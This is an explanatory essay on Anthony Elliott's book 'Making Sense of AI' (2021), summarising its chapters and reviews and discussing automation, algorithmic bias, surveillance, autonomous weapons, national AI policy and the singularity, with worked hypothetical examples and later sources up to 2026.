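# Anthony Elliott's "Making Sense of AI: Our Algorithmic World" (2021)

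## What is "Making Sense of AI", and how does it explain artificial intelligence?

*Making Sense of AI* (2021) is a 220-page introduction to artificial intelligence by the sociologist Anthony Elliott. Polity published it for students of the social sciences and humanities, and for general readers who know little or nothing about the subject. Elliott writes about how work, government, war and private life change as organisations hand more of their business to algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn data into a result, such as a prediction or a recommendation.

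Elliott came to AI from social theory. He wrote his doctorate at Cambridge under the sociologist Anthony Giddens and is well known for his work on identity, the self and globalisation. Between 2017 and 2019 he sat on an expert working group on AI at the Australian Council of Learned Academies. He was Research Professor of Sociology at the University of South Australia when the book came out. Adelaide University's profile page, *Anthony Elliott*, now lists him as Bradley Distinguished Professor of Sociology.

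The book is the second of three. In *The Culture of AI* (2019), Elliott argued that the AI revolution has less to do with future super-robots than with changes already under way in everyday life, from Amazon's recommendations to conversations with chatbots. *Book Review/Compte Rendu* (2020), in the *Canadian Journal of Sociology*, described that book as very much about people, not robots. *Making Sense of AI* extends the analysis to institutions. *Algorithmic Intimacy* (2022) narrows the focus to dating apps, therapy chatbots and online friendship. Elliott argues there that the danger to relationships comes from people unthinkingly fitting their lives to machine recommendations, not from digital technology as such.

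The paperback of *Making Sense of AI* appeared in Britain in October 2021 and in the United States in January 2022, which is probably why some reviewers give the year as 2022. Two of these reviewers are relevant below: Alla Gubenko of the University of Luxembourg (Gubenko, in *Book Review. Making Sense of AI*) and Dariusz Brzeziński of the Polish Academy of Sciences (Brzeziński, in *Book Review*).

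The book has eight chapters. The first, "The Origins of Artificial Intelligence", covers definitions and history. The second, "Making Sense of AI", covers the debate between people who doubt that AI is a revolution and people who are sure it is. Chapter 3, "Global Innovation and National Strategies", compares countries such as the United States and China, and chapter 4 is titled "The Institutional Dimensions of AI". The next three chapters cover work ("Automation and the Fate of Employment"), inequality ("Social Inequalities Since AI") and privacy ("Algorithmic Surveillance"). The last chapter, "The Futures of AI", discusses the COVID-19 pandemic, climate change and some longer-range visions of the technology's future.

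The account below of the debate between sceptics and transformationalists follows Elliott's own text. The rest relies on two reviews: Gubenko's, which gives page numbers, for chapter 1 and for automation and control, and Brzeziński's for the preface and Elliott's position in the debate.

### What counts as artificial intelligence

Chapter 1 opens with several competing definitions of AI (pp. 2–11). Gubenko thinks their variety illustrates the old difficulty that nobody can confidently say what an artificial version of intelligence would be, because nobody has settled what intelligence is.

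Elliott gives his own definition of AI in "The complex systems of AI", the opening chapter of *The Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI*, a volume he edited the same year. He starts from a 2017 British government white paper, which defines AI as technologies that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. Elliott finds this too narrow because it leaves out learning. The definition is arguably also too wide, since it would include a pocket calculator. Elliott instead defines AI as any computational system that can sense its environment, think, learn and react in response, and cope with surprises.

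A junk-mail filter shows how the definition works. The filter takes in a message, which is sensing only in a loose way. It learns from the messages that users have marked as junk, and it reacts by moving the new message or leaving it alone. When spammers change their wording, the filter either adjusts or lets the junk through. Elliott treats coping with such surprises as the mark of a high level of self-learning, and he concedes that many learning algorithms are easy to fool.

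This definition is workable, but in the same passage Elliott also suggests that machines count as AI when they reach "certain degrees of self-learning, self-awareness and sentience", which is a far stricter requirement. People can call a junk-mail filter AI without thinking it sentient, and the same goes for the chatbots, trading programs and billing systems that Elliott uses as examples. The looser definition fits these examples, but the stricter one, taken literally, would rule out most of his subject matter.

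Elliott attributes much of AI's spread to machine learning. He quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh on how earlier programmers were held back because they would have had to enter human knowledge into the machine fact by fact. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies a large body of data and a procedure for learning from it, and the system's performance improves as it works through the examples. Elliott singles out neural networks, which are layers of processing nodes loosely modelled on the brain, and "deep learning", which stacks many such layers.

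Elliott is more guarded about machines that talk. He says chatbots and virtual assistants draw their replies from an enormous stock of code, scripted utterances and recorded conversation, so they can respond to an unexpected turn only in minor ways. He qualifies this with "to date at any rate" and cites Google's Duplex as a sign that the limit was already weakening. The qualification was wise, because the reliance on scripted replies was a feature of particular products rather than of machine conversation in general.

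Chapter 1 also raises the question of whether intelligence is purely mental or needs a body. If intelligence includes physical action and interaction with one's surroundings, a program that only processes text lacks something important. According to Gubenko, Elliott proposes that the best way to pursue the question may be to study how society and technology relate. This does little to answer whether a program without a body can think. The handbook chapter is more helpful. Its definition of AI requires sensing and reacting, but Elliott counts both robots and "purely digital systems" as AI, which implies that intelligence needs an environment but not a physical body.

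Gubenko also reports the chapter's historical claim that today's devices come from a very long history of people making tools to do what their own bodies and minds do badly, and not only from modern science (p. 8). She mentions no specific inventions or dates from Elliott's account. The handbook chapter includes one example, an industrial robot that began operating in an Ontario candy factory in the early 1960s.

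The tool-making story doesn't fit easily with what Elliott wrote in the handbook that same year, where he calls AI "the metamorphosis of all technology" and says that this is what makes it revolutionary. An axe and a neural network may both be tools, but that leaves open whether their similarity or their difference matters more. Much of chapter 2 is about people who have chosen one answer or the other.

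### Sceptics and transformationalists

Chapter 2 of *Making Sense of AI* begins with the public argument over AI, in which some people foresee lost jobs or even human annihilation and others foresee growth and a better world. Elliott then groups theorists by how much they think AI changes. Sceptics, as he calls them, say that claims of an AI revolution are overblown. Transformationalists say that AI is creating a new era in which economy, society and politics all shift direction together. This division doesn't match the one between pessimists and optimists, because transformationalists include both people who expect AI to ruin the world and people who expect it to save the world.

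Elliott discusses the sceptics at some length. They mainly argue that people use AI to explain changes that have other causes, such as shifts in the international economy, in workplaces and in geopolitics. A hypothetical example is a company that blames robots for a plant closure when the real reason is cheaper labour abroad. The sceptics also see talk of AI as a cover story for large technology firms. They regard the familiar claims that AI grows exponentially, runs ever faster and is more complex than anything before it as myths that help firms and governments get their way. The books Elliott lists here include Bob Seidensticker's *Future Hype* and Gemma Milne's *Smoke and Mirrors*.

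Elliott then adds writers with a different complaint. Jaron Lanier, in *You Are Not a Gadget*, worries about technological futures that leave the human out. Nicholas Carr, in *The Glass Cage*, argues that people have badly underestimated the risks of automation. Carr is an odd fit here, because someone who thinks automation does grave and unnoticed damage does not think its effects are overblown. Elliott's "sceptics" thus include both people who doubt that AI is powerful and people who doubt that it is good. Evidence that AI was transforming every office in the world would weaken Milne's case but might well strengthen Carr's.

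Elliott makes several objections to the sceptics, some better than others. He detects foreboding, nostalgia and pessimism in them, but even if he is right, a nostalgic person can still be right about whether a product works. His stronger objection is that they rarely develop their criticism systematically and mostly avoid the broader effect of digital technology on the economy and manufacturing. Someone who says that AI is mostly hype needs to account for the factories and offices where work has changed, not just point out that Siri is less clever than its advertisements suggest.

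Brzeziński reports that Elliott finds the transformationalists' view as simplistic as the sceptics', and that he criticises over-optimistic assumptions about a "fourth industrial revolution". The handbook chapter suggests a further objection. Elliott writes there that AI produces more and more interconnected systems that learn, but does not automatically produce a common set of human reactions or values. People in different places can therefore respond differently to the same technology, and a theory that AI simply remakes society does not account for this.

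Elliott takes a position between the two camps, in Brzeziński's account by showing the diverse risks and opportunities that AI brings. Stated so generally, no evidence could refute this position, because every major technology has brought both. According to Gubenko, the last chapter concludes that AI is equally likely to solve global problems and to make them worse (p. 195). Neither outcome would refute this forecast either, since it gives even odds about a single future.

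Elliott's position does, however, depend on two testable claims. The first is that AI itself changes how institutions work. Researchers could test this by comparing firms that face the same markets and foreign competition, some of which use AI heavily and some hardly at all. If jobs and management changed in the same way in both groups, the sceptics would be right that "AI" is a name for something else. The second claim is that AI's effects vary with the society that adopts it. If countries with very different labour laws and politics all ended up with the same pattern of work and the same surveillance, that would support the transformationalists over Elliott. Without a test of this sort, his middle position is more an attitude than a theory, and neither reviewer reports one in the book.

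Elliott's own position leans toward the transformationalists. Before introducing either camp, he writes in his own voice that AI technologies create "novel social consequences and powerful global transformations". He says that conservatism, liberalism and socialism all grew up with industrial society and have failed to grasp what AI does. In the handbook, he cites without objection the claim by Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, that humankind has never experienced anything like the AI revolution. He agrees with the transformationalists almost completely about how big the change is, but differs about how uniform and how welcome it will be.

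### Institutions, automation and control

Elliott thinks that institutions, above all, are changing. In the preface, which Brzeziński quotes, he says that the digital revolution involves "advanced automation across modern institutions" (p. vii). He wants the reader to look beyond gadgets such as self-driving cars and talking speakers to banks, hospitals and armies, where the important change may not involve a visible object.

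In the handbook chapter, Elliott compares AI to electricity. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology that works behind the scenes. Algorithms execute trades, bill clients, plot flight paths and guide surgical care, and the people they affect feel the results without seeing the cause. The comparison is good up to a point, but an algorithm that ranks patients or borrowers sorts people, which electricity does not do. This is one reason a sociologist might care more about algorithms.

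Elliott uses the term "algorithmic modernity" for the condition in which algorithms and AI reshape both institutions and personal life. According to Adelaide University, he was instrumental in developing the theory, which mainly requires putting the digital revolution in the context of changes in economy, society, politics and culture. The theory is more a guide to studying AI than a prediction about it. On this approach, an economist who counts the jobs lost to a new system should also examine whether the system has changed who makes decisions and whom the public can hold to account.

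Gubenko finds a trade-off between automation and human control in two places in the book (pp. 29, 85). Automation can bring previously impossible gains in performance (p. 35), but the more an organisation automates, the less its people may be able to control what happens. Elliott writes of "complete handoff" (p. 84), the point at which people pass a whole task or activity to the machine.

Suppose a loan officer at a bank reads sixteen applications in an eight-hour day. The bank then brings in software that scores every application from 0 to 100. At first the officer still reads the whole file, treats the score as one more piece of evidence and sometimes overrules it. This is a partial handoff, because the software does the calculations but a person still makes the decision.

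Now the bank notices how fast the scoring is and asks the officer for 160 decisions a day. With three minutes for each, the officer only has time to glance at the score and sign. The handoff is now nearly complete in practice, even though a person still signs every loan and nobody at the bank decided to hand over so much. A year later the bank drops the signature, and the software approves or refuses applicants by itself within seconds, at almost no cost. If it has learned to turn down sound borrowers from one part of town, no employee is reading the files that would show the mistake.

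Elliott contributes the trade-off, the gain in performance and the idea of complete handoff. Gubenko draws on psychology from other research to explain why control is so hard to get back. She cites work on deskilling and on how abilities fade without practice. A loan officer who has not properly read a file for a year will be a poor judge when the software breaks down. She also discusses "cognitive offloading", the use of outside tools to spare mental effort, and asks how it differs from complete handoff. A shopping list is offloading, since the shopper still decides what to buy.

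Gubenko is also hopeful about AI. Giving routine work to machines frees people's attention for harder and newer tasks, and designers can build systems in which people and machines take turns and share information instead of competing. Drawing on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, she suggests that a person and a tool can form a single thinking system. A fair test of AI would then compare a person using the machine with the same person unaided, whereas the classic Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation.

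Her mention of the Mars rovers (p. 88) shows that the trade-off does not always apply. A rover lets scientists explore ground that people cannot reach, so it adds to what they can do without taking away any control they had. The bank officer, by contrast, could already do the job, and lost first the time and then the skill to check it.

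## What does the book say AI does to work, inequality, surveillance and war?

### Work

The bank's loan officer kept a job, and Chapter 5 is about what happens to employees like that as automation spreads. Brzeziński reports that Elliott accepts that algorithms make production more efficient but disagrees with people who expect the gains to provide for everyone.

Those people often talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", meaning a wave of digital technology to follow steam, electricity and the computer. In the optimistic version, machines destroy old jobs and create better ones, and workers take courses to qualify for them. This works only if there are enough new jobs in places where the displaced workers can live, and if the new skills stay useful after the next round of software. It also puts the burden on workers, since a government can always tell someone who is still unemployed to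 take another course.

Elliott answers on the last page of the chapter (p. 116) that more skills, retraining and education are not enough, and that people also need the means to "make decisions, and influence outcomes, about the place of work in our lives". This fits his complaint in chapter 2 that people often understand AI in solely economic terms.

In an invented example, two warehouses install the same software, which plans each picker's route around the shelves and sets a pace. Pickers used to collect 100 items an hour, and the new target is 140. In the first warehouse, the company sends Maria, a picker, on a two-day course. She learns to use the handset and read her performance score, but she still has to collect 140 items an hour.

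In the second warehouse, the company has to agree on the pace with its staff. They try 140 items an hour for a month, find that people are getting hurt, and settle on 110. At that pace, a picker collects the 800 items that used to take eight hours in about seven and a quarter, so they also agree to end the shift early. Daniel, who works there, has had almost no training, but he gets home about 45 minutes sooner. Although Maria has more skills, Daniel's situation is closer to what Elliott means by empowerment.

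The example also shows a weakness in Elliott's formula. He wants these capacities to develop "at the level of individuals", but Daniel didn't get his shorter shift as an individual. If he had asked alone, the company could have replaced him with someone willing to collect 140. Even a united staff may not hold out for long if a rival warehouse runs at 140 and charges less. Workers would then need a union that covers the whole industry, or a law, and Elliott mentions neither in his sentence. Training still helps, since the staff could hardly have argued about the pace without understanding what the software measured, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen to them.

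Some evidence for this view of power comes from *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI had disrupted. He thinks their employers are using the technology as leverage to deskill them and make their jobs less secure, much as factory owners did in the Industrial Revolution. Because the interviews cover only workers whom AI had already disrupted, they can show how the harm happens, but not how often it happens or how many workers have benefited from the same software.

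Merchant's findings support Elliott on retraining, because a course doesn't change who has the leverage. They support the rest of Elliott's book less, because Merchant doesn't think he is looking at a technological revolution, which puts him close to Elliott's sceptics. He still reaches much the same conclusion about power as Elliott, so the case for giving workers a say doesn't seem to depend on AI being revolutionary.

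Elliott's emphasis has changed since 2021. *Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024) returns to unemployment as one of many fears people now have about algorithms. In the We Society Podcast interview *Anxiety, Artificial Intelligence and work with Anthony Elliott*, which followed the book, the producers open with warehouses that use AI to fulfil orders and ask whether workers are becoming obsolete. They describe Silicon Valley as holding the power while governments and the public look on.

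In another interview, for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2024), Elliott seems more troubled by the power that people give away. He argues that they use apps and algorithms to escape uncertainty and are anxious to "outsource" the decision-making capacity that earlier generations fought for.

If he is right, this is a problem for the argument on p. 116, because people who want to be rid of decisions may not want more of them. But most of his examples are things like dating apps and shopping assistants, and someone who lets Netflix choose a film may still care a lot about the pace of work, where bad decisions do more harm. Elliott's remedy has also become softer. He now calls on governments, technology firms and users to create "emotional literacy" in how society deals with smart machines, which sounds similar to offering another course.

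### Inequality

Chapter 6 is about who loses most from AI. Polity, the publisher, says the book covers "the spread of racist robots and the automation of social inequalities". Most of the "robots" in this debate are ordinary software, which can discriminate by race without having any beliefs about it.

In *Race after Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin gives the phrase, already common in headlines, a more exact meaning: "social bias embedded in technical artifacts, the allure of objectivity without public accountability". One of her examples is Beauty AI, an online beauty contest whose algorithmic judges chose almost entirely white winners. Benjamin is concerned that similar judgements are now made in health, employment and criminal justice.

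According to Benjamin, some discriminatory designs openly amplify racial hierarchies, and some make bias worse while trying to fix it. Others ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. This could happen without anyone intending it.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, whose residents commit the same number of drug offences. For years the police have sent 80 patrols a week to North and 20 to South, and each patrol finds one offence. The weekly records therefore show 80 offences in North and 20 in South. A program trained on these records forecasts that 80% of next week's offences will be in North, so the police send 80 patrols there again and find 80 offences. The forecast looks perfect, but a forecast of 80% in South would have looked just as perfect if the police had started with 20 patrols in North and 80 in South.

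Deleting race from the records doesn't help. If most people in North belong to one ethnic group, the name of the district carries nearly the same information. A prejudiced police chief could have made the same mistake without a computer, but would have had to defend a hunch. Now the chief can point to a forecast that came true. Benjamin argues that automation can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while appearing neutral.

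Forecasts about a single person can do damage in another way. According to Western Sydney University's *Can a machine be racist*, a predictive policing program picked out a man named McDaniel. A social worker kept visiting him with referrals to job training, mental health and violence prevention programmes, and the police kept visiting to remind him that they were watching. His neighbours noticed, and a rumour spread that he was an informant. The rumour led to him being shot in 2017, and he was shot again in 2020.

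McDaniel's story is good evidence that a prediction can help cause the harm it predicts. It is weaker evidence of racism, because one man's case can't show how the program would have treated a similar man of another race.

An audit could show that. In another invented case, an auditor gives hiring software 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. One name in each pair is more common among white applicants and the other among black applicants. If the software shortlists 300 from the first group and 240 from the second, the names caused the difference. Nobody can run quite this test on a single human recruiter, who would recognise the first application on reading the second. The ability to test software this way is an advantage that talk of racist robots tends to obscure.

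But the auditor needs access to the software, which its owner may refuse. The paired test would also miss the patrol program's mistake, because that program doesn't use anyone's name. To catch it, someone would need a measure of offending that doesn't depend on where the police go, such as an anonymous survey of residents.

According to Brzeziński, Elliott handles inequality much as he handles work, by setting out the consequences of AI and then calling for a dialogue about new strategies to deal with them. This seems a bit thin, because the residents of North could discuss algorithms at length and still lack access to the records and the authority to move the patrols. Gubenko reports that the book introduces biased algorithms through the hopes and fears of technology experts, who are probably not the people such algorithms hurt most.

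### Surveillance

The police wanted McDaniel to know that they were watching him. The Panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century, works on the same principle. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. A guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see into the tower, so they never know whether anyone is watching and are safest behaving as if someone always is. Michel Foucault later used the design as a model of social control in general, because people who think they may be watched start to police themselves, even when no one is watching.

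Elliott draws on Foucault near the start of chapter 7 to convey the extent of digital control (p. 145). In Gubenko's summary, Elliott argues that people already conduct much of their public and private lives through technology (p. 144), so they can't avoid sharing information with it. Technology firms and governments turn that information into predictions. These predictions leave people exposed as citizens, customers and members of communities, and so threaten their freedom as well as their privacy.

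The book also discusses "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy in which firms profit by collecting data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it. A running app, for instance, needs a runner's location to measure a run. If the company keeps the record, it can work out where she lives and when she is usually out, and if the runs suddenly stop, it can guess that she may be injured. Advertisers will pay to know this, so the company has a reason to collect more data than the app needs and to nudge her towards whatever they are selling.

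The Panopticon fits this business in one important respect, since the company can see the runner but she can't see what it knows. Otherwise it fits rather badly. Bentham's prison works only if the prisoners know about the tower, whereas an advertiser does better if the runner forgets about the tracking, since she might otherwise switch it off. The advertiser also doesn't want obedience. A prison tries to make everyone behave the same way, but a firm selling painkillers wants to find the few people with sore knees.

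A University College Dublin (2020) notice of Elliott's earlier book, *The Culture of AI*, refers to a society "guided, sorted, tracked, traced, tagged and mapped" by AI. Foucault's model explains the tracking and tracing well, but it is less useful for explaining the guiding and sorting, which can happen without the person noticing or changing any habit out of fear. The model fits Maria's warehouse much better than the running app, because her employer wants her to see the score and work faster.

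Prediction also threatens privacy and freedom in different ways, and the threat to freedom needs more argument. A friend who correctly predicts that a diner will order the fish may reduce the diner's privacy a little without reducing their freedom. But the diner does lose freedom if the friend also writes the menu and lists only fish. Similarly, a company that predicts what people will watch, buy or read often also controls what it shows them next. Elliott makes a version of this point in the APA interview, where he says that delegating decisions to machines can narrow people's interests and constrain their desires.

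Elliott also asks who owns data, the people who generate it or the organisations that store and process it. Gubenko uses the term "statistical governance" for the power that owners gain from it. Giving people ownership of their own data would protect them less than it seems to, because companies can use other people's data to make predictions about them. Suppose Anna refuses to tell an insurer whether she smokes. The insurer has 10,000 other customers who shop as she does, all of whom agreed to answer, and 8,000 of them smoke. It can now put the chance that Anna smokes at about 80% and price her policy accordingly. A rule about what insurers may do with predictions would help her more than a property right.

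James Smithies (2025), in *The Power and Powerlessness of Component Analysis*, objects to the tone of this kind of criticism. He is reviewing *Algorithms of Anxiety*, but his objection also applies to the surveillance argument. He points out that algorithms are only one component of a larger system of software, networks, data warehouses and microchips, and he suspects that critics who mistake the component for the whole make people feel powerless. He mentions political activists who organise through digital media, rural Chinese communities that resisted mobile phones, and journalists in Africa who use digital platforms to sustain their work.

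These cases are evidence against the idea that technology simply determines how people live, but they are weaker evidence against Elliott's worry about data. An activist who uses a social network to gather a crowd serves her own purposes, but she also gives the network's owner a record of who came. Smithies concedes that surveillance capitalism will be hard to control.

### War

Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, endorsed Elliott's book as a guide to a world of new forms of surveillance "and, ultimately, automated warfare". Surveillance and warfare are closely connected, because an army has to find a target before striking it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says the automation of targeting has reached a peak on battlefields from Ukraine to Gaza. Automated war can still employ a great many people. Carnegie adds that precision weapons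 and unmanned vehicles require extensive training and logistics, as well as whole organisations devoted to finding targets.

The publisher, Polity, lists "warfare and lethal autonomous weapons" among the book's subjects, although no chapter title mentions war. Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Elliott wrote about military AI in 2020 and again in 2024.

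The earlier piece, by Elliott and Boyd (2020), in *The transformation of mobility*, treats AI weapons as part of a broader change in how people, objects and information move around. In the APA interview, Elliott starts instead from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who held that techniques come before goals, so that once people can do something, the ability becomes their reason for doing it. Elliott thinks automated weapons are an example, and says that states are now "literally outsourcing killing to smart machines". He cites an estimate by Sir Roger Carr, formerly of the arms company BAE Systems, that some forty countries have developed killer robot technology, but admits that there are no precise figures. The estimate is also a poor guide to how much these weapons are used, since it might count a country with one prototype the same as a country with thousands of drones at the front.

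Armies often have good military reasons to automate, so Ellul's principle is not a very convincing explanation of why they do. A drone that needs a radio link to its pilot is useless once the enemy jams the link, so a commander will want one that can finish the attack alone. The principle does capture how rivals can push each other along. Each side automates because the other has jammed its drones, or may automate first, and both end up in a situation neither would have chosen. Elliott and Boyd had written that the effects of these technologies depend on decisions people make now. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Ellul, and it seems the better view.

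Autonomous weapons may have been used in combat before the book was published. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025), an interview with Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology, opens in Libya in March 2020. Libyan forces there sent Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, small four-rotor helicopters carrying explosives, after people they suspected of working with General Khalifa Haftar's militia. The magazine calls this the first known use of killer robots against people, based on a UN report that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The report is strong evidence of how the drones could operate, but it doesn't by itself establish that one of them chose and killed a particular person. In October 2023 a Ukrainian drone company confirmed that autonomous drones were in use on the battlefield in Ukraine.

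Other military AI identifies targets but does not fire weapons. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, examines target-recognition software that the Israeli military has had in service since at least 2021 and has used in Gaza since October 2023. Downey argues that such systems keep producing new threats to act on and also provide an excuse for the political choice to keep fighting. Elliott's sceptics make much the same complaint about companies. On Downey's account, the software does matter, since it shapes what the military regards as a threat, but describing its use as "outsourcing killing to smart machines" is risky because it repeats the excuse.

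Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review of the sociologist Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War*, makes a related complaint about the popular picture of automated war. It treats the Terminator as a convenient distraction from the important change, which is the gradual automation of the military's whole organisation as Silicon Valley merges with the defence industry. This is much closer to Elliott's account of automation across institutions in his preface than to his comments on killer robots in a 2024 interview. The preface is probably more useful for understanding Gaza, and the interview for understanding the drones in Libya.

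International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed a ban in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

What the treaty covers would depend largely on its definitions. A ban on weapons that attack without a human decision would cover a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own, but it might not cover a program that proposes a hundred targets a day to an officer who has a minute to approve each one. Like the loan officer, that officer could approve strikes without really deciding on them.

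## What does the book say about national AI policy, ethics and the future?

### National strategies

Chapter 3, "Global Innovation and National Strategies", compares the United States, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and others. According to Brzeziński, Elliott examines how far each has put algorithms to use. Brzeziński mentions no ranking or proposal for regulation, so the chapter is probably best read as a comparison rather than a set of policy recommendations.

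Elliott writes in chapter 2 that existing policy frameworks neither reflect a proper understanding of AI nor respond to it effectively. If he is right, every strategy in chapter 3 was inadequate in 2021, including those of countries that used a great deal of AI. A country's use of AI can easily differ from its strategy, since a government can publish an ambitious plan while its hospitals still rely on old technology, and companies can adopt AI quickly in a country with no plan. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), an article that appeared within weeks of the book, instead starts with the visions of a good society in European and American policy documents.

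A 2020 episode of the podcast Seriously Social gives a clearer idea of how Elliott compares countries. Australians were arguing about COVIDSafe, a government app that recorded who had been near whom, and he told them to look abroad. Singapore had a very similar app. China's app was compulsory and linked to the user's identity number, and it showed a green, amber or red light that determined where the user could go. Developers in Europe, he said, were working on an app that would have more privacy safeguards and let people travel between EU countries. These governments faced the same virus with much the same phones but made different choices about compulsion, which fits Elliott's view that a technology's effects depend on the society that adopts it. However, the apps were too new for him to compare their results, so he could compare only what governments wanted from them.

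American policy in late 2026 is divided. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Congress had no consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. Trump had warned the states in December 2025 not to regulate AI themselves, but they are going ahead. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, describes legislation on chatbots that talk to children, on employers' use of AI and on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. But state lawmakers have retreated from broader attempts to hold developers accountable for bias.

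The European Union has an AI law, but its rules for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains why. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, the year Elliott's book came out, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The final Act appeared in 2024. In May 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October they had published one standard.

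Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little has as much reason to be dissatisfied with the changes, because the protection now comes later.

China puts more weight on security. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes Chinese policy as focused on regime stability, public safety and control over data and AI models. But China also promotes AI development. Its interim measures for governing AI call for "placing equal emphasis on development and security", and its priority appears to be spreading less advanced AI through everyday life.

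Elliott's choice of places has held up well, including the United Arab Emirates, which may have seemed out of place beside two superpowers and a continent. The Atlantic Council's *The New Playbook for AI Leadership* (2026) treats the UAE as an emerging AI power that has used state coordination, long-term planning and public money to spread AI quickly. The UAE will also host the first foreign site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

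Governments now worry about who controls the AI they use, as well as how much of it they have. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, describes a race for "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workers and companies. Suppose a hospital in Toronto uses AI in every ward but stores its records with an American company. The hospital would count as a success in a comparison of AI adoption, but the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities compel the company to hand over data even if it is stored in Canada. Chatham House gives this as one reason middle-sized countries want their own systems. It says only the United States and China are trying to dominate the most advanced AI.

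Wang argues that the more sharply leaders feel the rivalry, the more their governments invest in their own capacity. The four countries studied, the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, had all built up their capacity, so the study can't show how often leaders feel threatened but don't invest.

Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, think too many governments are trying to own every layer of the technology. They would rather countries used AI in industries they are already good at. Bangladesh, for example, could use computer vision to check the quality of the clothes it makes. On this view, Elliott was right to look at adoption. But Kerry and Mishra rely on a map of private investment in AI companies by headquarters country, and a company's headquarters may be far from the factories that use its software.

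### The pandemic and the climate

Chapter 8 considers AI's future partly through the COVID-19 pandemic and the climate crisis. On Seriously Social, Elliott's main example of AI helping in the pandemic was the search for drugs. IBM, Google, NASA and others had pooled their computing power, and scientists using Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, were narrowing billions of molecules to millions. He said they did in a week what used to take six months.

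That is a large gain at one stage of a long process. If the search takes six months and the laboratory tests and clinical trials take another five years, cutting the search to a week shortens the total time by less than a tenth. Elliott made a similar but more general point, that technology is not enough by itself.

He also described a drone his university was developing to measure the temperature and breathing rate of people in a crowd. A health department could use it to find an outbreak, though police could presumably also use it to watch a protest. Elliott thought people had good reason to worry about the data COVIDSafe collected, but had to weigh that worry against a very dangerous virus. This is sensible, but it leaves open what should happen to the drone and the data once the virus is less dangerous.

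According to the publisher's description, Elliott's book covers AI's "decisive role" in confronting global risks and how algorithms affect the search for energy security. A hypothetical example, not from Elliott, shows how AI could both help and harm the climate. A town gets most of its electricity from wind, but because its forecasts are poor, it also burns enough gas to supply 20 megawatts in case the wind drops. Better forecasts from AI cut this to 5 megawatts. Then a company builds a data centre in the town that draws 30 megawatts. If gas has to supply them, the town burns more than it did before, so its emissions depend largely on whether anyone approved the data centre.

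### Artificial life and the singularity

The chapter also discusses two longer-range visions, which Brzeziński names as "networked artificial life" and "technological singularity". Artificial life usually means software or machines that do some of what living things do, such as reproduce, compete and adapt. In a networked version, many such systems would affect one another without a person directing each step. Even if no single system were very clever, the network could behave in ways that nobody designed.

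The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee the future. The argument for it is that if an AI can design a better AI, the better one can design its own successor more quickly. If the first new generation took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, the total would approach 24 months but never exceed it, so in theory an unlimited number of generations could arrive within two years. In practice, some limit would intervene, such as the time needed to build computer chips.

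This argument depends entirely on the time between generations halving. If every generation takes 12 months, two years bring only two. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the gaps might grow, to 18 months and then 27, even with machines doing the research. So the main disagreement about the singularity is over whether AI's help in building AI grows faster than the difficulty, more than over whether AI can help at all.

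Gubenko says the chapter examines some "over-blown" claims about AI but doesn't say whether the singularity is one of them. The singularity should suit Elliott's approach, because he is at his best on institutions and a speed-up of this kind would probably begin inside particular companies. Their managers would decide how much research to hand to AI and how much to tell the public about the results.

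### Forecasting an algorithmic world

Elliott's conclusion that AI is equally likely to solve global problems and to worsen them (p. 195), as Gubenko reports it, is nearly useless as a forecast. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day will be accurate, but won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. "Equally likely" also doesn't have to mean 50% each, because both outcomes can happen. AI could help to cut emissions while widening the gap between rich and poor, and the chance of each might be 90%.

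The sentence makes more sense as a refusal to forecast. On the next page, in a passage that Brzeziński quotes, Elliott says there is "everything to play for", which suggests that he thinks the outcome depends on what people do. If so, he has a good reason not to predict it. But he could still say which choices matter. A doctor who doesn't know whether a smoker will quit can still tell him what will probably happen if he does and if he doesn't. Elliott could have made similar conditional forecasts about data centres or disease-tracking apps, and readers could have checked them later.

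Gubenko raises another difficulty. If the world is algorithmic, as in the book's subtitle, the future should be predictable, because an algorithm is a fixed procedure and anyone who knows it and the data can work out the result.

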